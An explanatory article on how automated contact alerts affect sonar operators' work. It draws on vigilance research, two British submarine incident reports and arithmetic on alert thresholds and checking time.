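# How automated contact alerts change the work of sonar operators

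## What sonar operators do and where automated alerts enter

Sonar is the use of sound to find and follow objects in water. Light and radio waves fade quickly below the surface, while sound can travel for many miles, so the crew of a submerged submarine relies on sonar for most of what it knows about the ships around it. Surface warships, helicopters and patrol aircraft use sonar to look for submarines. Sonar operators watch the screens and listen on headphones. When they notice a new sound, they work out what is making it and tell whoever steers the ship or plans the search.

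A contact is anything sonar detects that may be a vessel or other object of interest, and classification means deciding what kind of object it is. Software now helps operators notice contacts. An automated alert, or cue, is a signal from software that a piece of sonar data deserves an operator's attention, for instance a coloured box around a faint line on a screen. The operator then has to check whether the line means anything. Alerts therefore move some of the operator's effort from searching to checking, and how much this helps depends on which part of the job was causing problems.

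### Passive sonar, active sonar and the waterfall

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound, the "ping", and picks up the echo. The delay gives the distance. Sound travels roughly 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an echo that returns after four seconds comes from an object about three kilometres away. Other vessels can hear the ping, so submarines use active sonar sparingly, as a US Navy captain explains in DVIDS's *Sonar Provides “Window to the World” for Submariners, Captain Says*.

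Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the listener's presence. Underwater microphones (hydrophones) turn sound into electrical signals, and a computer prepares these for an operator who, in the U.S. Navy's description, looks at, listens to and analyses them. The sonar gives a bearing, the direction of the sound, but no distance. In *Up periscope*, a simulator study of submarine teams, Stanton, Roberts and Fay taught their volunteers that the bearing is the only definite information they would get. The contact's speed is an estimate, as is anything derived from it.

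The operator's main screen is the "waterfall", which plots direction horizontally and time vertically. Each time the array of hydrophones returns data, the system draws a new line at the top, brighter where the sea is louder, and pushes the older lines down. A ship that stays louder than the background leaves a streak. If the streak runs straight down, the ship's bearing is not changing, which can warn of a collision if the operator's own vessel is moving.

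In *All at Sea with User Interfaces*, Fay, Stanton and Roberts describe three sonar displays. The broadband display adds up sound over a wide range of frequencies, and operators use it mostly for detection. The narrowband display separates the frequencies, which operators compare with a database to identify the vessel. The DEMON (demodulation of noise) display shows the beat of the propellers, so operators can count shafts and blades and see how fast they turn.

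Sonar operators still rely on headphones. US Navy instructors interviewed for Hedrick's *Submarine Sonar Technicians Detect, Track, Classify* (2015) described five people in a small dark room, all wearing them. The broadband operator continuously searches the full circle around the submarine. A watch lasts six to eight hours, with one operator rotating every hour or two. Aaron Amick, a retired US sonarman, gives a similar account in TWZ's *How Submarine Sonarmen Tirelessly Hunt For Enemies They Can’t Even See* and splits classification into two steps. The operator first forms an impression by ear of whether the contact is sea life, a merchant ship, a trawler, a warship or a submarine. The operator then spends 30 to 45 seconds analyzing engine type, pumps and propeller blades to confirm or correct that impression.

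### One contact through a British control room

In *Better Together*, Stanton and Roberts describe who does what in a Royal Navy submarine. They worked with serving submariners in a simulator, mainly to see whether a different room layout (and, in one version, a smaller crew) would help. The roles are easier to follow with a real contact as an example, so this section uses one from an accident in the Irish Sea on 15 April 2015. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) described the accident in its *Report on the investigation of the collision between the stern trawler Karen* (2016). The Navy refused MAIB inspectors access to the crew, so the account of events on board relies heavily on the Navy's own summary.

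The submarine was heading south-west at 10 knots, deep enough to pass beneath any merchant ship. Its sonar operators were sweeping the arrays by eye and ear, work that Stanton and Roberts describe as typically divided with one array to each operator. At 15:56 they found a new contact just to the left of the bow. Louder ships on similar bearings had covered its sound until then, an effect known as masking. The contact was *Karen*, a 19-metre wooden trawler towing a prawn net at 2.8 knots.

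An operator who wants to designate a contact asks the sonar controller for permission. After designation, the system attaches a tracker, a label that automatically follows the contact's bearing. The controller runs the sound room, which is separate on British submarines because operators once worked by ear alone and needed quiet. The controller also checks the operators' work and decides which contacts to pass to the operations officer in the control room. Up to six operators may have to report through this one person. When Stanton and colleagues ran ten teams through a simulated return to periscope depth, the controller and the operations officer were the busiest people in the room, and the link between them was a likely bottleneck. Only one of the teams consisted of Royal Navy submariners, but the structure would create the same bottleneck with any crew. Software that doubles the number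 of possible contacts does not increase how many the controller can check and pass on.

Classification came next. The operators listened to *Karen*, estimated how fast its shaft was turning and studied its propeller. They heard no trawl noise, which is the sound of nets and cables moving through the water or along the seabed. The operators reported what they had heard and the command team classified the contact as a "small merchant vessel", whereas in Stanton and Roberts's scheme the operator makes the classification.

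The motion analyst then used that label to estimate the ship's course, speed and range. An analyst receives a series of bearings, called cuts, and looks for a combination of course, speed and range that fits them all, called a "solution". Many solutions can fit the same cuts. The bearing of a crossing ship changes at a rate equal to its speed across the line of sight divided by its distance, so a slow ship nearby and a fast ship far off can produce the same cuts. If the submarine is stationary and the analyst assumes a ship is doing 10 knots when it is really doing 2.8, the estimated range will be about 3.6 times too great. The submarine's own movement complicates the calculation, but *Karen*'s range was also overestimated.

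Analysts can also estimate speed from the propeller, but the same label can make this estimate wrong. They divide the shaft's turns per minute by the number of turns that type of vessel needs for each knot. *Karen*'s shaft turned between 213 and 240 times a minute when trawling. At 220 turns a minute, an illustrative merchant-ship ratio of 22 turns per knot would give a speed of 10 knots. Because *Karen* was dragging a net, the true ratio was nearer 79, which gives about 2.8 knots.

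A submarine can test a solution by turning, because changing course alters how the bearings move. This submarine had turned 15 degrees to the right after detecting *Karen*. The officer of the watch, under the commanding officer, decides where to go. A merchant ship was no danger to a submarine at that depth. The submarine then turned left to work out the range of other contacts. At 16:05 it caught *Karen*'s fishing gear and dragged the trawler backwards at about 7 knots until a cable snapped. The four men on the trawler got home safely.

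The trawler *Karen* had been a known contact for nine minutes, so an alert announcing its presence would have added nothing unless it had picked the trawler out earlier from behind the louder ships. A warning that the classification looked doubtful might have helped much more. Fay and colleagues point out that the British system gave no such warning, though it may have had the capability. The sonar and command teams were also short of time. There were 36 other vessels within ten miles, and the MAIB inspectors concluded that the teams had become overloaded.

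### From the air and from the shore

The division of labour varies. French submarines split the sonar job among a listener, a classifier and a coordinator, according to *The Sonar Operator* by Thales, a sonar manufacturer. The differences are larger for operators who work outside submarines.

Because a patrol aircraft has no hull in the water to carry hydrophones, its crew drops sonobuoys, floating devices that listen below the surface and send the sound back by radio. The operator monitors a few separate feeds from scattered points rather than one array that covers all directions, and a submarine may be audible on one buoy but not on the next. Fuel and buoy batteries limit how long the crew can listen.

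One obvious use of software is to help a crew follow more feeds. In July 2026 the US Navy tried a system called SensorMAX with MH-60R helicopters and sonobuoys off Hawaii, and Australia, Britain and the United States have run trials on patrol aircraft under their AUKUS defence pact. Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* that the system's maker, Lockheed Martin, claims SensorMAX lets a crew manage eight feeds at once, twice as many as before. This figure does not measure how many submarines crews find.

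An acoustic analyst works on recorded sound, often ashore, and France's navy has a centre for the purpose. The analyst can replay a passage as often as necessary and doesn't have to help keep a ship safe at the same time. The *Karen* collision shows how the extra time can help. At about 16:10, the chief petty officer in charge of the sonar team went to the control room to report an unusual noise, which the command team attributed to a tile coming off the hull. Analysts who later studied the recordings could clearly hear the trawler's propulsion stop, one cable run out and the other break. However, they also had the advantage of knowing that there had been a collision.

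### The terms for measuring the work

A few terms recur whenever researchers compare operators, software, or the two together.

| Term | Meaning | Sonar example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | A real target that the operator or the software reports | An operator marks a faint streak, and it is a submarine |
| Miss | A real target that the operator or the software fails to report | A quiet submarine crosses the display and nobody marks it |
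| False alarm | A report of a target where there is none | The software marks a rain squall as a ship |
| Prevalence | The share of examined items that are real targets | Two streaks in 1,000 come from submarines: 0.2% |
| Precision | The share of alerts that turn out to be real targets | Three of a watch's 20 alerts are vessels: 15% |
| Workload | The demand a task places on limited time and attention | An operator has 13 contacts to sort out before surfacing, not four |
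| Situation awareness | Knowing what is around the vessel, what it means and what it will probably do next | The officer knows that a streak is a trawler, that it has a net out and that it will cross ahead |
| Degree of automation | How much of a task the machine does, from gathering data to acting on it | One system only cleans up the signal; another also names the ship and proposes a turn |

*Karen* was a hit if the task was to find vessels, but a miss if it was to find fishing vessels, which the Navy's rules required submarines to keep 4,000 yards away from. That crew would get full marks on a test that scored only detection.

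The mix of vessels in the area also mattered. Tracking data showed 61 fishing vessels and eight others, but the command team believed that most of its contacts were merchant ships. Even if only fishing vessels make trawl noise, a contact without it is more likely to be another kind of vessel than a fishing vessel only if operators can hear the noise from more than about 87% of the fishing vessels. They could not count on hearing that many in such crowded water, where the noise of one ship masked another's.

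The standard definition of situation awareness concerns what an individual perceives, understands and expects, but Fay and colleagues argue that in a control room this awareness is spread across the whole team and its equipment. The operator knows what a contact sounds like, the analyst knows its estimated range, course and speed, and the officer of the watch knows what the submarine is about to do.

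### Where software can enter

Software can filter sonar data, flag a contact, suggest its class or recommend an action, and most operators already work with some of these functions. Some lay accounts are outdated on this point. PBS's *Sonar room*, for example, describes technicians as relying on their own skill rather than on computers to identify a contact.

In the US submarines that TWZ describes, electronics amplify and clean the signal, then sort it by direction, before an operator sees it on a screen. Designers take care not to remove the sound of a contact along with the noise, because an operator cannot check what never reaches the display. Any threshold carries the same risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering*, a set of course notes, warns that setting the threshold too high in an active sonar receiver reduces the ability to detect.

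An automated alert, in the strict sense, flags a sound for the operator. Amick describes "threat events" that the crew's computers store in advance. When incoming sound meets an event's requirements, the display marks it. Practice evidently varies, since the British system that Fay and colleagues describe did not highlight faint or intermittent traces. Automatic trackers are closely related to alerts. They store a contact's recent history before the operator asks for it, but they also lose contacts, and the operator has to notice when that happens.

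Amick's threat events are rule-based automation, in which software applies a condition that someone wrote, such as a tone in a certain band lasting a certain time. An operator who knows the rule can work out why a mark appeared. In machine learning, people supply labeled examples instead of writing a condition, and a training process adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Either kind of software can do any of the jobs listed above. The word "AI" does not always make clear which kind is meant. Amick also mentions artificial intelligence algorithms that flag possible targets for operators to verify, but does not explain how they work.

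SensorMAX is the second kind, and it does more than flag contacts. Lockheed Martin (2026) calls it a "rapidly retrainable" sonar expert, and retraining it is a new job for operators. When a new target turns up, operators on the ground label its sound, retrain the model and send a small update to the aircraft. Peck reports the company's estimate that one round takes less than five minutes. The operators' labels therefore affect how the software classifies later sounds. If they labelled a silent trawler "merchant", the update would spread the mistake to every aircraft that received it.

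A Lockheed engineer told Fabey, in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, that the AI-enhanced sonar system's initial identification of submarines went better than expected. That remark is hard to use without figures for hits, misses and false alarms.

None of these systems explicitly recommends a manoeuvre. The Royal Navy's submarine command system comes fairly close, because officers steer by the picture it presents. It estimates a contact's course, speed and range from sonar bearings, and it follows a fixed rule that gives periscope information priority over sonar information. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the near miss* (2020) describes a near miss that followed from this rule on 6 November 2018, between a submarine at periscope depth and the ferry *Stena Superfast VII*, which was between Belfast and Cairnryan with 282 people on board.

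The periscope watchkeeper overestimated the ferry's distance, so the system's track, which relied on his figures, showed the ferry doing 15 knots when its real speed was 21. The sonar team saw that the bearing was holding steady and started the emergency procedure for a close contact. The commanding officer cancelled the procedure because the system's picture suggested that the ferry would pass about 1,000 yards away. The ferry turned after its lookout spotted the periscope, and it passed at about 250 yards. The submarine should have dived when the ferry was 900 yards away. The sonar team had been right to worry, but the rule for combining the data did not account for a bad estimate at the periscope.

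## How well operators detect contacts without an aid

The sonar teams in both British incidents had already found the vessel that caused the trouble, but alerts are mainly for contacts that operators miss. Navies do not know how many contacts are missed, because operators cannot log a submarine they did not detect. Mackie (1964) summarised a long series of experiments for the US Navy in *Six Years of Research on Human Factor Problems in ASW* (ASW is anti-submarine warfare) and described the number of detectable targets that go unnoticed as unknown. In 2007, the Canadian defence researchers Arrabito, Abel and Lam still reported in *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task* that no data on sonar detection performance were available.

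The evidence comes mostly from simulators and laboratories. Arrabito and colleagues say that a typical watch lasts two to three hours in a helicopter, four to eight in a patrol aircraft and eight to twelve in a ship or submarine, and that days or weeks can pass without a target. To calculate a detection rate in an afternoon, an experimenter has to present targets far more often than they appear on a real watch.

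### The vigilance decrement

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on the alertness of tank crews, describes how British aircrews searched for German submarines by radar on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War. The longer they watched their screens, the more blips they missed, even though they were thoroughly trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

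Mackworth built a clock with a blank face and a single pointer that moved one step a second. Volunteers had to report when the pointer jumped two steps instead. It did this twelve times each half-hour, at intervals of 45 seconds to ten minutes. Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Mackworth saw a similar decline when people listened for sounds.

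Detection falls as a person keeps watching for rare signals, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, the fall was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. In the US sonar room that Hedrick described, where one operator rotates every hour or two, most of the loss would have happened well before the first rotation.

Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports that volunteers who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered fully. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. Their detection worsened while they waited for the call, but rose sharply when it came with a message urging them to try harder. Mackworth also gave some volunteers a second display on which an aircraft entered a "danger zone" and told them to expect more signals then, but this had no effect.

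The detection rate at the start of a session matters as much as its later decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to nearly 75% in one group, and from roughly 70% to a little above 50% in the other two. Even fresh volunteers missed about 15% to 30% of the signals, so a rest schedule that eliminated the decline would still leave many missed signals that an aid could detect.

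Researchers have argued for decades about what declines. They usually frame the argument with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell a target from the background) from the criterion (how sure the person has to be before reporting a target).

Suppose the strength of an operator's impressions from background noise follows a bell curve, and a target shifts that curve up by two standard deviations. An operator who reports everything above the midpoint between the two curves will get 84% hits and 16% false alarms. If the operator becomes more cautious and raises this criterion by one standard deviation, hits drop to 50% and false alarms to about 2%. Now suppose the criterion stays at its original level but the operator becomes less sensitive, so that a target shifts the curve by only one standard deviation. Hits again drop to 50%, but false alarms stay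 at 16%, so the hit rate alone cannot show whether an operator has become more cautious or less sensitive.

In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline in detections during a watch to a stricter criterion, meaning that observers became less willing to report a signal. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a different version of the Mackworth clock test, found a loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from noise. Swets concluded in 1977 that growing caution often explained the whole decline and nearly always explained part of it. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 later studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of the conditions. Sensitivity seems most at risk when observers have to compare each new signal with a remembered one. Arrabito and colleagues say this applies to sonar, because operators have to remember what the target sounds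 like.

People may also stop paying attention. Someone who daydreams for five minutes reports no targets and no false alarms, so their statistics can look like a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity. In the experiments that Mackie summarised, watchkeepers looked away from the screen more often as time went on and missed more signals when they did, but they also missed some while looking straight at it.

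How much an alert can help depends on why the operator missed the contact. A coloured box may draw back the attention of an operator who has looked away, but one who saw the streak and judged it too weak to report may dismiss the box as well.

### Simulated sonar watches

Some researchers doubted that a clock test was very relevant to sonar. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, cite an early critic, Elliott, who wrote that close simulations of radar and asdic (an old name for sonar) had never produced the usual rapid decline in detection. Detection sometimes deteriorated slowly over two hours, but more often it did not deteriorate at all.

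*Aural Detection Performance Over a 129 Minute Simulated Sonar Watch* (Russotti and Greeb, 1973) provides good evidence for Elliott's side. Eighteen experienced sonar operators from US submarines each sat at a console for 129 minutes and turned a handwheel to listen in different directions. The sound of a contact rose above the background noise as the wheel came within about 36 degrees of the contact's bearing, and faded again as the wheel moved past it.

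The watch had three 43-minute parts. In each, the operator searched for five recorded contacts over 25 minutes, then spent about 18 minutes searching for a sixth, with no sign that anything had changed. The sixth contact was the same sound every time and started too faint to hear. If the operator swept past it three times without reporting its bearing to within five degrees, the experimenter made it 2 decibels louder. After a correct report, the experimenter moved it elsewhere and made it 2 decibels fainter. This procedure converged on the level at which the operator could find the contact half the time.

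The operators' level of detection did not differ significantly between 43, 86 and 129 minutes, or from a test the day before. They had between one and 11.5 years of experience in sonar, and the correlation between experience and detection was close to zero.

Russotti and Greeb limited their conclusion to watches on which contacts come often enough to keep the operator alert. On this watch, the five recorded contacts filled 22 to 24 minutes of each 25-minute search, so the operators rarely listened without a contact present.

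The experimenter also told the operators whether each report was right. Mackie (1967), in *Human Factor Problems in Anti-Submarine Warfare*, describes such feedback as almost totally absent from routine operations. The operators had no wristwatches, and Russotti and Greeb thought that performance might have suffered if the men had known how long they had been on watch, as any operator at sea does.

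The scoring also overlooked short lapses in searching. A contact counted as missed only after three sweeps, so an operator who stopped turning the wheel for a minute lost time but was not penalized. The experiment measured how faint a sound the men could detect while searching, not whether they would have kept searching through six hours without a contact. With only 18 operators, it could also have been too small to detect a modest decline.

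Mackie's experiments suggest that sonar operators detect fewer contacts on watch than when fully alerted. The operators made about 20% fewer detections, even though the signals were strong enough to detect readily, and the drop appeared within the first few minutes. They also made about 13% fewer detections when they had to search the whole of a circular active-sonar screen than when they expected the target on a particular bearing. An accurate alert tells the operator where to look, so the 13% is a rough guide to what good cues might add, at least on the screens of that period.

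Mackie's findings may differ from Russotti and Greeb's partly because listening and watching are different tasks. People generally stay alert longer when listening than when watching, since they can hear a sound whichever way they are facing. The 1973 operators worked by ear alone, whereas the modern operator's main search display is the waterfall. Mackie found that detection was best when operators could both see and hear the same signal, which is a good reason to keep the headphones. He also found large, stable differences between individuals, and those who stayed alert to pictures did not necessarily stay alert to sounds, so an average across operators and tasks hides these differences.

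Detection also depends on how long a signal lasts. Thackray and colleagues had 48 students watch a simulated air traffic control screen for two hours. Occasionally an aircraft's altitude changed to 999 and stayed there until the student responded or a minute had passed. The students missed one of the 1,920 signals.

Response time was a better measure of the students' attention. Students with four aircraft on the screen took an average of 2.5 seconds to respond, those with eight took 3.7 seconds, and neither group slowed down significantly during the session. Those with sixteen took 7.6 seconds on average, and their slowest responses got slower as the session went on while their fastest barely changed. Thackray and colleagues suspected lapses of attention, and in some cases the recordings showed that the student's eyes had closed.

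A steady contact also leaves a lasting streak on a waterfall display, so an operator whose attention lapses is more likely to find it late than to miss it altogether. The delay can still be dangerous, because a submarine doing 10 knots, like the one that caught *Karen*'s net, covers about 300 metres a minute. Brief sounds, such as a hull popping as a submarine changes depth or a rudder squeaking, are easier to miss because they may have stopped by the time the operator's attention returns.

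### Rare targets

Thackray's students had 20 signals an hour to find, and Mackworth's volunteers had 24. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so the detection rates in these studies overstate how well observers would do with fewer signals an hour.

Baddeley and Colquhoun measured the effect of target rarity in 1969 by showing volunteers a row of six discs every two seconds. In a target row, one disc was slightly larger than the rest, and these rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total. When targets were rarer, volunteers found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they required stronger evidence before reporting a target.

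Arrabito and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Colquhoun varied the number of targets separately from the share of events that were targets. Only the share made a significant difference. If sonar works the same way, a submarine could be harder to notice among many fishing boats than in a quiet sea, even if the boats' noise doesn't mask it.

This caution is partly reasonable, because an operator who has learned that almost every faint streak is nothing should want good evidence before calling one a submarine. But a submarine may appear only as a faint streak. Expectations can also change what operators hear, according to *Research on Factors Influencing the Interpretation of Sonar Signals* (Mackie, 1974). In one experiment, researchers played recordings to experienced operators and suggested what each contact might be. Half the suggestions were plausible but wrong, and the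 suggestions influenced which clues the operators reported.

*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* covers much lower rates, using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game based on baggage screening. Detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold fall in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Players did extremely badly on the rarest items. The analysis looked at how often each type of item appeared, not just how often a bag contained any target. This matters for sonar because an operator may find dozens of merchant ships in a watch, which keeps the overall rate of contacts high, while submarines remain rare.

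Searching a still image is an imperfect model of sonar. Once the player gives up on a bag, a miss is final, whereas a sonar operator keeps getting new data about the same piece of sea and can change their mind. This difference probably makes rarity look more damaging in the game than it is in sonar. But each new bag also prompts the player to start looking, and an operator watching a quiet waterfall display gets no such prompt.

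Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, used a task closer to a sonar watch. Volunteers monitored 8 to 20 grey discs that kept fading and brightening, and had to notice when one stayed faint for longer than usual. Target events occurred with a probability of 25% for some volunteers and 75% for others. Volunteers still did worse when targets were rarer, so the effect isn't confined to still pictures. However, submarines appear far less often than targets did even in the 25% condition, so these results can't be used to estimate a sonar operator's miss rate.

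They do give a reason to distrust detection rates from exercises. Mackie complained that crews in training exercises had no real opportunity to report a submarine that was not there, and wanted exercises in which expecting a target did not help. A crew that knows a submarine is somewhere in the area will probably detect it more readily than the same crew would on a routine patrol. (Rarity also affects how many of the software's own alerts turn out to be real, which is a matter for whoever sets the alert threshold.)

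### What operators choose to report

Wylie and Mackie (1972), in *Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting*, count a contact as detected only if the operator reports it, because the ship cannot react to a contact that the operator notices but does not report.

Eighteen experienced operators worked through the same three-hour series of sonar pictures twice, in different weeks. The series had 72 sequences, and 48 of them contained a simulated target. In the first week, civilian researchers ran the session and asked the operators to report any contact they would report during routine operations. In the second week, a Navy commander in uniform told them that the pictures were recently acquired data, that the work would help to develop tactics against Soviet submarines, and that it was extremely important to identify every valid contact.

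The operators did better for the commander. With pings that swept through a range of frequencies, their false reports fell by half, while their correct reports fell by only 4%. With steady-tone pings, false reports fell by 31% and correct reports rose by 20%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the commander always came in the second week and the pictures were the same in both weeks. However, the researchers never told the operators how they had done, which gave them less to learn from.

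Wylie and Mackie thought that operators on ordinary peacetime duty would be stricter about what they reported than in either session. Most objects that return a submarine-like echo are not submarines, and every false report goes to an officer who may be displeased. It is easiest for operators to report only what they are nearly certain of, but then they also leave out real contacts.

A survey of 99 destroyer officers and 119 sonar operators shows how little guidance a cautious operator could expect. The respondents ranked 17 imaginary situations and largely agreed on where missing a submarine would be worst, but they disagreed about false contacts. In the wartime situations, 55% considered false contacts most serious and 28% considered them least serious.

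Instructions can greatly affect how many targets people detect. In a simulated listening task from 1967, Colquhoun told people in some sessions to report a target only when they were certain, and in others to report anything that resembled one. They detected a substantially higher percentage of the targets under the looser rule. A navy could therefore get some more detections by loosening its instructions, if its officers accept the extra false alarms.

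Adjusting the equipment can also help. On one type of circular active-sonar screen, Mackie found that only about 4.5 decibels separated a signal operators detected 10% of the time from one they detected 90% of the time. When a ship's operators replaced their preferred settings with ones the researchers had worked out by experiment, they gained 3 decibels. A trial that compares new software with operators whose screens are badly adjusted will therefore overstate the software's benefit, because better settings could have produced some of the same improvement.

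### Putting artificial targets into the watch

If operators become less alert because targets are rare and they get no feedback, a navy can supply both targets and feedback. Signal injection inserts artificial targets into an operator's display to maintain attention and measure performance. Mackie recommended it in 1964 and thought it would require only minor changes to existing shipboard equipment. He wanted the officers of the watch, rather than other members of the sonar team, to choose the signals and monitor the results.

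*Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) reports four experiments that combined artificial targets with performance feedback. In all four, people detected targets markedly faster than they did without this treatment, and the advantage generally grew as the watch went on. They also spent significantly more time looking at the search display. They became more willing to report a target (a lower criterion in signal detection theory), but they also became better at telling targets from noise (higher detection efficiency).

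False alarms increased modestly. Mackie and colleagues judged this tolerable because detection was much faster and participants quickly recognised most of their false alarms and reported them as such. A fifth experiment, with trained sonar operators and prototype displays for an advanced sonar, confirmed the benefits. It is better evidence of how operators would perform in a real sonar room than most of the laboratory work, although using a prototype display still differs from working a quiet patrol.

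Mackie and colleagues showed that the higher signal rate from the extra targets could not explain the whole improvement. Feedback is the obvious candidate for the rest. Crews never positively identify many of the contacts they meet at sea, as Mackie had noted in 1974, so an operator who gets one wrong may assume they were right and repeat the error. The correct answer is always known for an injected target, so the operator can be told about a mistake.

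The reason feedback helps is less clear. Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, ask whether it works by informing people or by motivating them. If it works mainly by motivating them, an officer who takes an interest might provide much of the same benefit as a score on the screen.

Not every added task keeps people alert. Paavola and Moore had half of their volunteers respond to a red circle that occasionally flashed on the display, an idea taken from lifeguarding. The task did not reduce misses of rare targets, and it increased misses of common ones, which narrowed the gap between the two. The red circle looked nothing like the target, a fading grey disc. Arrabito and colleagues advise that injected signals should closely resemble the real target. Operators then have to do their actual job to find them.

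Navies can also use injected targets to count misses at sea, since whoever inserted the targets knows how many there were. The count would not quite describe an ordinary watch, because the artificial targets make the operator more alert, but it would come from real operators and real background noise. The same targets would also give operators practice in searching by themselves once software finds most of the contacts.

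## Choosing how often the aid should alert

Most detection software gives each piece of data a score and alerts the operator when the score passes a threshold. Hydro International's *Automated Side-scan Data Analysis* describes such a program for side-scan sonar, which makes pictures of the seabed. The program looks for a strong echo followed by a shadow, gives the pair a score that rises with the object's width and height, and reports a detection if the score is high enough. A lower threshold would pick up smaller objects but also produce more reports of sand waves, whose echoes often resemble those of real objects.

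The best threshold depends partly on how serious a miss would be. *Classification for Big Dataset of Bioacoustic Signals Based on Human Scoring System* (2013), a paper on recordings of marine animals, suggests avoiding misses when the animal is endangered and avoiding false alarms when it is common. By that reasoning, a navy looking for submarines should set the threshold low. But someone has to check every alert, and will spend nearly all of that time on false alarms when targets are rare.

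### Misses and checking time

Suppose that software scores *N* items during a watch and that a share *p* of them are real targets (the prevalence). The software flags a share *H* of the real targets (the hit rate) and a share *F* of everything else (the false-alarm rate). The operator spends *t* minutes checking each alert. Then:

- expected alerts = *N* × [*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F*]
- precision = *p* × *H* ÷ [*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F*]
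- total checking time = expected alerts × *t*

In this example with invented numbers, a watch produces 1,000 items, one of which is a real target, and each alert takes four minutes to check. At a loose setting, the software flags 90% of real targets and 5% of everything else. On average, that produces 0.9 alerts from the target and about 50 from the other 999 items, so the operator spends about 203 minutes checking 51 alerts. At a strict setting, the software flags 70% of real targets and 0.5% of everything else, and the operator spends about 23 minutes checking alerts.

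| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected alerts | Precision | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very loose | 99% | 25% | 251 | 0.4% | 16.7 hours |
| Loose | 90% | 5% | 51 | 1.8% | 203 minutes |
| Strict | 70% | 0.5% | 5.7 | 12% | 23 minutes |
| Very strict | 50% | 0.13% | 1.8 | 28% | 7 minutes |

All four rows describe roughly the same detector at different thresholds. A target shifts the bell curve of scores up by about three standard deviations. Over ten such watches, the detector would miss an average of one target at the loose setting and three at the strict setting.

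Compared with the loose setting, the strict setting saves three hours of checking per watch, which the operator could spend searching the display without help. Whether to choose it depends on the value of the extra detections the loose setting provides. Moving from strict to loose finds 0.2 more targets per watch and adds 181 minutes of checking, or about 15 hours for each extra target, which a navy at war might accept. Moving from loose to very loose adds about 148 hours of checking for each extra target, and no operator can fit the 16.7 hours of checking it requires into one watch.

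Engineers usually compare thresholds using a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. DOSITS's *Detection Threshold for Sonar* recommends using the curve to help choose a threshold. But the curve doesn't show how common real contacts are or how long alerts take to check. When real contacts are rare, a false-alarm rate that looks small on the curve, such as 5%, can still give the operator about 55 false alerts for every real one.

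Another approach is to start from the time available. An operator who can spare an hour can make 15 checks, which in this example means a false-alarm rate of about 1.4% and a hit rate of about 79%. If the crew monitors twice as many feeds in the same hour, as Lockheed Martin says SensorMAX allows, the false-alarm rate has to halve and the hit rate drops to about 71%. The crew covers more sea but is less likely to be alerted to any one submarine in it, unless the new software also detects submarines better.

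*Underwater Barrier Sensing Under a Network False-Alarm Budget* (2026) treats the threshold this way for a network of passive sonars. In its model, lowering the threshold improves detection at every range but also raises the number of false alarms. At the settings it considers, changing the false-alarm rate by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 corresponds to a change of only 0.24 to 0.43 decibels in the signal that the sonar detects half the time. A navy could therefore remove about a third of these false alarms by giving up less than half a decibel of sensitivity.

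A better detector reduces misses and false alarms together. In the same model, the distance between the two bell curves, in standard deviations, is

*d* = √(listening time × bandwidth) × signal-to-noise ratio

so listening four times as long doubles the separation if the sound stays steady. Even doubling the listening time would cut the checking at the loose setting from 203 minutes to about 12 for the same 1,000 items, with no loss of hits. The alert would come later, however, and a brief sound might be over before the longer listening period did any good.

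The formula also assumes that false alarms come from random noise. Wylie and Mackie thought that noise was an insignificant source of false contacts at sea, at least in active sonar. Noise rarely marks the same place on the display for several pings in a row, whereas a false contact is usually a real object whose echo persists. Listening longer makes such an object clearer too, so the software has to classify it in order to reject it.

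Designers can also shorten each check. In Hydro International's example, hydrographers reviewed all 24,726 automatic detections from the two survey areas to establish which were real. That would take about 1,650 hours at four minutes each, or about 69 hours at ten seconds each. A quick look may be enough for a seabed image, which shows the object and its shadow at once, but a faint line on a passive display may need several minutes of listening.

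Cues do not necessarily save time, even on images. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, had 36 active-duty military personnel search sonar scans of the seabed for target-like objects. In sessions when they were alert, participants took 103 minutes on average with cues and 89 without, though the evidence for a real difference was weak. They found 79% of the main targets with or without cues. Each cue added work because participants had to open a box and accept or reject the cue, as well as mark the object and rate their confidence. The cueing system copied the performance of equipment in service, so its hit and false-alarm rates are secret, and outsiders can't calculate whether a stricter threshold would have saved time.

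### When alerts come in bunches

At the loose setting, checking alerts takes 203 minutes of an eight-hour watch, or 42% of the operator's time. If the 51 alerts were evenly spaced, one would arrive about every nine minutes, leaving more than five minutes for other work after each check.

Real alerts are unlikely to be so regular, because one event, such as a fishing fleet coming into range or the survey vehicle crossing a field of sand waves, can produce many of them. Suppose twelve alerts arrive at even intervals over ten minutes. Checking them all takes 48 minutes, and the operator reaches the last one about 34 minutes after it appeared. A vessel doing 10 knots covers more than ten kilometres in that time.

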